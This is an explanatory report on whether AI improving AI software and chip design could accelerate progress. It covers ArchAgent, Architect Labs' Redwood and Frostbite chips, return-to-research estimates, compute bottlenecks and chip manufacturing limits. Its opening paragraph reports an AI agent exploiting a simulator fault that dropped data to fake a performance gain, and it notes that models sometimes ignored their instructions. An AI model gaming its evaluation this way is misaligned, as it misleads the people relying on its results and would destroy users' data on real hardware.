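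In an early experiment ArchAgent appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%, but it was exploiting a fault in the simulator. When a rule refused to store certain data in the cache, the simulator dropped the data instead of writing it to memory, which saved the processor time. On a real chip this would have destroyed the user's data. Gupta and colleagues call this a "simulator escape" and note that researchers built these simulators for people acting in good faith.

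People also had to check that the winning rules could be built and stayed within the memory limit, because the models sometimes didn't follow their instructions. The simulator doesn't estimate how much area a rule would take up or whether it would slow the chip's clock, so the gain in a real chip could be smaller than 5.3%.

Slow simulation was another obstacle. One full test on SPEC could take more than 12 hours, and tests with several processor cores took two to four days. ArchAgent therefore used shortened tests during the search and ran full tests only on promising rules. A better language model might need fewer attempts, but it wouldn't make each test faster.

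Some changes don't need a new chip. Gupta and colleagues picked 13 numbers in one of ArchAgent's rules that designers could leave adjustable on a chip, and had ArchAgent tune them separately for each program. This raised the rule's advantage over Mockingjay to 2.4% in under eight days, although they tuned and tested the rule on the same programs, which favours the tuned version. If chip designers leave more settings adjustable, AI could keep improving a chip after it leaves the factory.

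ArchAgent's cache rules were for general-purpose processors, not the AI chips that do most of an AI model's calculations. *ArchAgent v2* (2026) extends the method to another part of the processor, the prefetcher, which loads data before a program needs it.

### Redwood

Architect Labs, a startup in Palo Alto, wants AI to do the whole job of designing a chip. It came out of secrecy in June 2026 with $24 million from investors including Jeff Dean and executives from OpenAI and Nvidia, according to The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M*. At the time, ETN noted that the company hadn't shown a working chip or explained where people still made the crucial decisions.

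According to the abstract of *Redwood* (August 2026), two human architects wrote a high-level specification for an AI chip, and the company's AI system produced everything below it, including the logic, tests, mathematical proofs and kernels, in under two weeks. When the architects changed the specification, the system could verify a new version and have it running in under 48 hours.

The turnaround was quick because Redwood runs on an *FPGA*, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading a new file. Engineers often use FPGAs to test a design before they pay for manufacturing. An FPGA is slower than a chip made for one design, but designing for it avoids the hardest part of layout because the circuits are already on the silicon.

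Architect Labs says that tests of every block reached 95% coverage, a measure of how much of the design the tests exercised, such as the share of its lines of code that ran at least once. High coverage doesn't guarantee correct results in every situation, and bugs often appear only in rare combinations of events. The company also says that the first version it moved from simulation to the FPGA had no errors. That would be impressive for human engineers, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

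Redwood's advantage over existing chips is only a projection. Architect Labs compared it with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices. Both ran Qwen3 0.6B, a language model with 600 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the results in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*:

| | Clock speed | Tokens per second | Power |
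|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood prototype, measured | 250 MHz | 12.1 | No figure |
| Jetson Orin Nano, measured | 1,020 MHz | 28 | 2.59 W |
| Redwood as a manufactured chip, projected | No figure | 49 | 1.335 W |

The prototype was less than half as fast as the Jetson. The projected chip would be 1.75 times as fast and use about half the power, so it would do about 3.4 times as much work per watt.

The projection seems to assume that if the prototype ran at the Jetson's clock speed, everything else would speed up in proportion. It would then produce 12.1 × 1,020/250 tokens per second, or about 49, which is the company's figure. But a chip that writes text for one user spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and a faster clock doesn't make the memory faster. The estimate could still be right if the manufactured chip has fast enough memory, but that can't be tested until someone makes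 the chip.

Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that Nvidia plans to release a successor to the Jetson in the first half of 2027. Nvidia says the new model will have twice the inference performance of the Orin Nano Super, the current improved version.

Architect Labs also tried a small version of the loop central to the argument from redesign. It ran Qwen3 on the Redwood prototype, connected the model to its design system, and had the model look for ways to improve the operations it was running. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* reports that the system found several ways to improve the circuits' timing and the kernels. The company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement.

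The label is defensible, because a model helped to improve the hardware it was running on. But the improvements would only make Qwen3 run faster, letting it try more ideas in the same time. Its weights stayed the same, so it would be no better at designing the next chip. Qwen3 also worked inside a larger AI system, and the company hasn't said how much the model contributed. A more convincing experiment would repeat the loop many times and check whether each round brought as much improvement as the one before.

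### Leaving the architecture to AI

Two people still wrote Redwood's specification. By November 2026, Architect Labs had given AI more of the design work on Frostbite, a general-purpose processor. Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite* reports that people chose the programs it had to run well and the criteria for judging it, while AI agents read research papers, compared architectures and took the design to a layout. The agents chose an unusual approach from 1990 that breaks a program into small steps the processor can carry out in any order.

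In simulations of 25 programs, Frostbite averaged 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional processor core of similar size, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*. The company had used ten of those programs to tune the design, so the average for the other 15, 3.83 times, is a fairer measure. The advantage ranged from 1.15 to 23 times, depending on the program.

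The company won't name the core it used for comparison, citing legal reasons. It was also a fairly simple core that carries out instructions strictly in order, unlike the main processors in most laptops and servers. Frostbite's clock speed fell from 800 MHz in an early estimate to 500 MHz in the final layout. Redwood has not been through layout yet, so its projected speed could fall in the same way. The team deleted the agents' first written plan, which was 141 pages long, after the first version of the logic, because many of its estimates were far from physically possible.

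Frostbite is the best evidence so far that AI can choose a processor's architecture, in addition to working out the details of a given one. But the evidence is weak until somebody manufactures the processor and outsiders test it, and Architect Labs has not announced a date for that.

Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led AlphaChip, have founded Ricursive Intelligence, a company with a similar goal. Sequoia Capital, which invested in it, hopes that AI can automate the whole design process, from architecture to layout, and cut it from years to days. The founders believe that chip design is what limits the supply of computing power. These are the ambitions of people with money in the company, and the experience of AlphaChip is a reason to wait for results that others can check. Even if a chip took only days to design, a factory would still need months to make it.

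## Do software gains speed up further gains?

A new chip design can't be used until a factory makes the chips, but better software lets an AI company do more research with the chips it already has. This can sustain an acceleration only if further improvements don't get harder to find too quickly. Chalmers's proportionality thesis assumes that they don't, and economists have tried to find out from data whether that is true.

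### How research gets harder

Most of this work starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). For AI software, the model is:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. *R* is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The left-hand side is the speed at which efficiency improves.

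The exponents are *elasticities*, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input while the other inputs stay the same. If λ is 0.7, then 1% more research effort makes efficiency improve about 0.7% faster. λ is below 1 when people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a fixed team would improve efficiency by the same percentage every year, but when β is above zero, its percentage gains shrink as the software gets better.

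The *return to research*, *r* = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ*R*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>. This rate stays constant only if *R*<sup>λ</sup> grows as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>, so λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, we can therefore estimate *r* by dividing that rate by the growth rate of research effort.

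*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing steadily. Progress in AI would probably slow down too if a fixed team of humans did the research. But if AIs do the research, better software increases the amount of research that the same chips can do.

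### When AI does all the research

In the simplest case, AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, and λ is 1, so twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much research as the last one, but the AI does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup>/2, or 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>, times as long.

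If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much research, done at twice the speed, so it takes twice as long. If *r* is 1, it takes twice as much research at twice the speed, so it takes the same time as the last. If *r* is 2, it takes only 1.41 times as much research at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes eight months, roughly the pace that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for human researchers.

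| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold gain) | Time for 10 doublings (1,024-fold gain) | Limit of the total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 21 years | 682 years | None |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | 80 months | None |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 32 months | 50 months | 73 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 22 months | 26 months | 27 months |

When *r* is above 1, the times add up to a finite total, as they did in Chalmers's speed explosion. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite after 27 months if *r* were 2. That is impossible because some minimum amount of calculation must remain, and *r* would fall as software approached that limit.

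An *r* slightly above 1 makes little difference at first. With *r* at 1.2, the first five doublings take 32 months, compared with 40 months at a constant pace, and that difference would be hard to detect in real data. With *r* at 0.5, efficiency keeps rising, so AI could still pull far ahead of people, but it would take centuries.

If AI researchers duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1 and each doubling takes 2<sup>λ(1/*r* − 1)</sup> times as long as the last. Progress still speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when *r* is below 1, but more gradually. With λ at 0.5 and *r* at 2, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before.

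### Estimates of the return to research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. They compare how quickly algorithms improved in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that their estimates of *r* range from 1 to 4. At *r* = 4, each doubling would take 0.59 times as long as the last.

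*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2. Tadepalli also lists estimates from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, and from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Evidence | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
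|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | None listed | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

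Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. Davidson and Houlden say that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on earlier figures from Besiroglu and colleagues, so the estimates are not fully independent. All the estimates also come from years in which researchers had more compute each year, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may be due to the extra compute.

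Davidson and Houlden guess that a software intelligence explosion has a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. These figures also depend on how much AI speeds up research when it first takes over the work, and on how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They apply only if AI can do all the research, which it can't yet do.

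### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the work. In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI from the same training compute. The more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

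return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and set its response to efficiency at 6.5, so capability rises by 6.5 points when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points when it doubles. The response of research effort to capability then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

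If researchers make algorithms 1% more efficient, the next model scores 0.065 points higher. If each point adds 15% to research effort, effort rises by about 1%, which is just enough to produce another 1% gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have no direct measurement of that effect, so they make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point ((ln 4)/16 = 0.087). Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to meet the threshold.

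This puts the strength of the loop at 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or about 0.56. A 1% improvement from outside the loop leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If chips and staff kept growing as before, progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, but it would then stop accelerating. METR's finding that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast is compatible with a loop of this kind.

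All the inputs are weak:

| Input | Value | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and effort both tripled each year | Few data on models since 2024 or on how companies divide their research spending |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 6.5 | How ECI scores rise with training compute | Assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect |
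| Response of research effort to capability | 0.087 | A survey of Anthropic staff | People probably overestimate their gains, and their work is only one part of research |

Changing one of these numbers can reverse the conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ho that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of development, grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the return to research becomes ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% per ECI point, below the rough estimate of 9%. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and staff gave it for Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

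Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the effect from spending. A company that spends efficiently buys each input until an extra dollar on any of them brings the same benefit, so the share of research spending that goes on running AI models indicates how much those models contribute. The response of research effort is this share multiplied by a number that describes how well a more capable model substitutes for more copies of a weaker one. Estimates of that number from older data range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI for the response to reach 0.15. No company publishes the share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

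That share appears to be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute that runs coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average over 16 points can hide a much larger recent effect. If the last 4 points had doubled productivity (an invented figure), they would have added about 17% each, which is above the threshold. The loop has probably averaged below 1 since early 2025, but these data can't rule out that it is now close to 1 or above it.

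The speed of progress doesn't show whether software gains speed up further gains. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes this feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, a small extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the improvement fades. In his basic model, more chips and staff make progress faster without changing this number. AI could therefore improve quickly while the number is below 1, or slowly at first when it is above 1.

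In Burtsev's model, the time an improvement takes to reach the next model also limits how fast the loop can run. If that takes six months and the number is 1.5, the extra gain can grow by at most 50% every six months, however much research the company does in between. Companies can also speed up each other's progress. If two companies each have a number of 0.6 on their own, and each gains another 0.5 from the other's advances, their combined number is 1.1, so AI progress could sustain its own acceleration even though neither company could do so alone.

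### More AI researchers or better ones

The simple case treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much work AI can do on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Efficiency here refers to running AI models, whereas *A* in the Jones model refers to training them. If only efficiency improved, AI would need less and less compute for its own tasks, but people would still slow progress on the rest, while if only capability improved, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration sustains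 itself only if the returns to both are above 1.

The capability return depends on METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. The resulting return is 3.45, which is above 1, but the 95% range runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

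The efficiency return is much closer to the threshold of 1. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by research staff growth of 0.86 a year, both on a logarithmic scale, to get 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient to run, just above the required factor of 2. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of his simulations. He stresses that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it is only a share of input combinations, which he chose to cover the published evidence.

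This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues, who ask how strong the loop has been recently. Tadepalli asks what would happen as AI took over a growing share of research, so the loop could fail today but work later. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45% of his uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Better data on the cost of running AI would therefore reduce that uncertainty more than better data on what AI can do.

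### Can a fixed number of chips test all the ideas?

Tadepalli leaves out *experimental compute*, the compute researchers use to test ideas. It could be the main obstacle, because even a million AI researchers would be of little use if they all had to wait for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

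How much this matters depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements. Economists measure substitutability with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so more careful thought can make up for fewer experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the whole project.

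Suppose a company has one unit of compute and one unit of research labour, which count equally and together produce one unit of research. With σ at 2, a hundred times as much labour would multiply output by about 30. With σ at 0.5, it would multiply output by only 1.98, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out how σ affects the loop in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, whether the loop keeps accelerating depends on the return to research, as in the simple case. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling however many AI researchers there are. Progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made further percentage gains easier to find. If that were true, a fixed team of people would have produced an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition fairly implausible.

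The estimate of σ uses 27 annual observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies used far more of it per employee. In the simpler version of the model, the estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

The other version accounts for the growing size of leading models. If researchers have to test ideas on models close to the leading size, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced the amount of compute with the number of experiments it could support at close to the leading size. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

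The data are too poor to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. If the share really was constant, its exact size wouldn't matter. But assuming a constant share also meant assuming that the number of near-leading experiments never changed, and the second version depends on measuring that change. The first version is also uncertain, because its estimate fell to 0.89, below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

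The substantive disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute. If researchers can learn what they need from a model of fixed capability, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments they can run on the same chips. But if they must always test on something close to the best current model, the gain disappears, because better algorithms also make the best model more capable, so the test models have to be more capable too.

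AI could also get better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave. Whitfill and Wu allow for such predictions but keep their accuracy fixed. If that accuracy improved along with the AI, a shortage of chips would matter less. Better judgement about which experiments to run would also help, though presumably less and less once the wasteful ones were eliminated.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

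There is some evidence that small experiments miss a lot. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace the sources of past gains in training efficiency, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated at about 22,000-fold in total between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, reversed individual innovations, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same performance.

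Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement was only 7.9 times, compared with 21.7 times when the individual results were multiplied together. Adding published estimates for innovations not included in the tests still left the total below 100 times.

The missing gains seem to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the *transformer*, the architecture behind today's language models, with the *LSTM*, an older type of network. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extended these results to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early transformers accounted for a gain of 352 times. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data added a further gain of 3.7 times.

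Together, those two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Both yield much larger gains on large training runs than on small ones.

This is a problem for measuring progress by comparing new models with old ones. Suppose developers invent nothing new and train the same type of transformer with more compute every year. Efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year if measured against an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage widens with scale, but it wouldn't grow at all if measured against an ordinary transformer.

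An AI company with a fixed number of chips couldn't get gains of this kind by training ever larger models. Tadepalli calculates that the gains that don't depend on scale grew by only 0.09 a year on his logarithmic measure, a tenth of his central figure. Using that figure alone would put the efficiency return at about 0.1, and the loop would almost stop. A shortage of compute could also keep researchers from recognising good ideas, since an idea that looks mediocre in a small test might be excellent in a large one.

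The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, and the conclusion depends on the trend holding for models thousands of times larger. The study also covers only innovations up to 2023, so it leaves out later methods, including the reinforcement learning used to train models that reason at length before answering.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large scale, but suggest this was because developers expected more compute every year and so had little reason to look for methods that work best on small training runs. If the supply of new chips stopped, people or AI could start looking for them. That is plausible, and university laboratories already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how many such methods exist. If there are few, the estimates of *r* from the past decade are too high for a world with a fixed supply of chips.

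### Why a burst of progress can stall

Acceleration can also begin and then stop, because AI is better at improving some parts of the system than others. The simplest cause is that some parts have little room for improvement. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the maximum speed the chip allows, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Training methods may have much more room, since people have already improved some of them by factors of hundreds.

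Further gains also shrink as the parts of training that AI doesn't improve take up a larger share of the compute. Suppose two processes use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute from 2 units to 1.1. The process now accounts for only 9% of the total, down from 50%, so the next 1% improvement to it helps less than a fifth as much. A loop that started with a strength of 1.2 would be down to about 0.2. The same limit applied when Google's AlphaEvolve made a kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

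Cunningham and colleagues call the result a *growth spurt*. Progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it can already improve well, then slows until AI learns to improve the others, which could set off another spurt. They expect the largest gains from changes that are easy to test, such as making a finished model run faster. Architecture changes are harder to test because they may need large training runs.

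In a METR experiment from July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain. The agents' first gains cost less than that, but their progress had nearly stopped by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The published curve of the agents' progress comes from a single run, and a more capable model might get further. But the curve suggests that, for a given model, running more agents for longer brings much less than a proportionate gain.

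### Acceleration in tasks that are easy to check

AI could also get much better at improving AI without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter for the wider economy, and the loop requires only the narrow ones.

A program can measure how fast a kernel runs or check a mathematical proof, so an AI can practise on millions of such tasks and learn from the results. Finding out whether a business strategy or a new medicine works takes much longer, and there are fewer examples to learn from. A narrow acceleration would probably include much of software and mathematics as well as AI research, but progress could lag far behind in work that is harder to check.

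Progress in broad ability could even slow down while algorithmic progress accelerated. Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 9, then in a little under 7, and that these doublings add 4, 2 and 1 points to some measure of broad ability. Broad ability then rises by 0.33 points a month during the first doubling, 0.22 during the second and 0.15 during the third. The ECI might not show this slowdown, because benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to score.

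Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, and AI's record so far fits that view. AI has done best on tasks where a program could score its work, and worse at choosing research directions. But narrow progress could spread to other fields. An AI working only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use them. Either would help most in fields where data are scarce.

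## How quickly do better chip designs become more computing power?

Estimates of the software loop usually hold the supply of chips fixed. In practice, AI companies buy more chips every year, and AI now helps design them. But after a finished design is sent for manufacture (tape-out), it can take a year or more before the new chips do much useful work.

### From tape-out to useful work

After tape-out, the factory makes *masks*, patterned plates that act as stencils for the circuits. *Lithography* machines use light to print these patterns onto a silicon wafer, and the factory builds the chips layer by layer in hundreds of steps. It then tests the chips, cuts them apart and packages the good ones. For most AI chips, *packaging* means mounting the processor beside stacks of *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. The packaged chips go into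 racks of servers, and the racks go into a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them. Engineers also have to port the software to the new chips, which includes writing new kernels.

| Step | Rough time | Has AI shortened it? |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing masks | Days to weeks | Somewhat |
| Making the wafers | 12 weeks on average, 14 to 20 for advanced chips | Little sign of it |
| Testing and packaging | 6 weeks | Little sign of it |
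| Building a data centre and connecting power | About four months at the fastest, often years | Little sign of it |
| Porting software | Two months for three models on OpenAI's Jalapeño | Yes |

Processing wafers, then testing and packaging the chips, takes four to six months in total, according to figures the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, published in 2021. Faster computing can save days in making the masks. Nvidia said in 2023 that its graphics chips could do overnight a mask calculation that used to take two weeks, and a year later that an AI method had doubled the speed again. AI can also help a factory spot defects, but every wafer still has to go through every step, and many steps are physical or chemical processes that nobody can rush.

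According to ServeTheHome, the Jalapeño chip was running Codex by early 2026, only months after tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. But OpenAI planned to start using the chip in its data centres by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Even if AI had cut the 16 months of work before tape-out to zero, the project would have taken 13 months instead of 29, making it only 2.2 times as fast.

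### Replacing a fleet

A new chip also has to replace old ones or run on extra power. Suppose a company already uses all the electricity it can get, and a new chip does twice as much work per watt. Each year the company moves a third of its power to the new chip. After one year, two-thirds of the power still runs old chips and one-third runs new ones, so total capacity is 2/3 + (1/3 × 2), or about 1.33 times the original. It reaches about 1.67 times after two years and 2 times after three.

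The next table adds two cases: a single design that is ten times as efficient, and a new design every year that is twice as efficient as the last.

| Years | One design, 2 times as efficient | One design, 10 times as efficient | A new design each year, each 2 times as efficient as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 7 | 2.33 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 9.33 |

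Even a brilliant design raises capacity gradually, because the company can't replace all its chips at once. But in the last column, capacity doubles every year from the third year on, as fast as the designs improve. Once the original chips are gone, the newest third of the fleet alone provides a third of the capacity the company would have if it could replace every chip at once, so total capacity is at least that high. Slow replacement therefore delays a feedback loop but doesn't stop it, provided that factories can make enough of the new chips.

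In practice, the stock of AI chips has been growing so fast that replacing old chips matters little. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025. If so, about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of the year was less than a year old, and a new design could make up most of the total soon after mass production began.

That growth depended heavily on extra electricity. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.33 a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest individual machines had doubled every nine months, as the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year. Their power use doubled every year, so performance per watt rose by a similar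 factor of about 1.28 a year (1.6 × 1.6/2). At that rate, a company with a fixed power supply would need about 2.8 years to double its computing power.

### Memory, machines and electricity

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the total computing capacity of AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. In October, it published a newer estimate showing slower growth in the capacity of chips sold each quarter, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. The quarterly capacity sold had grown about sixfold in 2023.

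The seven-month figure covers all the chips in existence, while the nine-month figure covers only new ones. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. Epoch sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume.

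A design can have a large effect quickly once it is in mass production. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to around 800,000 chips, while their combined computing power doubled because Broadcom had shifted to a more powerful type. Raw computing power may also understate the benefit to AI research, because a company that wants more AI researchers needs the capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and communication between chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by an index that includes all three, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power alone.

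Memory is one of the tightest limits. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) held back AI chip production in 2025, while processor dies were in sufficient supply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that by May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips. SK Hynix, a leading HBM maker, expects shortages through 2030. A better processor design does little to ease the shortage unless it needs less memory for the same work.

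New chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the leading AI chips, broke ground on its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A factory for the most advanced chips also needs extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them, roughly 50 a year. AI could help ASML's engineers design a better machine, but ASML and its suppliers would still have to build it out of thousands of very precise parts.

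Electricity is harder to generalise about because so much depends on the site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s, which would draw over 10 gigawatts before counting cooling and other overheads. American power plants completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to selling electricity, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. But companies can sometimes avoid the wait. Elon Musk's xAI opened the first phase of Colossus 1 in 2024 after 122 days of work, by moving into an existing factory and running gas turbines on the site. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since then.

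None of these limits has stopped computing power from growing so far, but they make it unlikely that a sudden improvement in chip design would increase capacity just as suddenly.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

In *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Forethought separates three feedback loops and estimates the chance that each could keep AI progress accelerating by itself:

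| Loop | What AI improves | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, so that the same chips achieve more | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The design and manufacture of chips, so that each chip does more | About 65% |
| Chip production | The number of chips that factories make | About 80% |

These percentages describe whether progress would keep speeding up, which can happen even if each round of a loop takes years. The fastest loop can therefore have the lowest chance. Better algorithms get harder to find, whereas a second identical factory makes as many chips as the first and requires no new discoveries. This is why chip production suffers least from diminishing returns, even though it has the longest delays. The percentages are Forethought's judgements. It explained its reasoning only in words and based it on mathematical work that Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden had not yet published.

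For decades, the number of transistors that fit on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated that keeping up this pace took 18 times as much research effort by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s.

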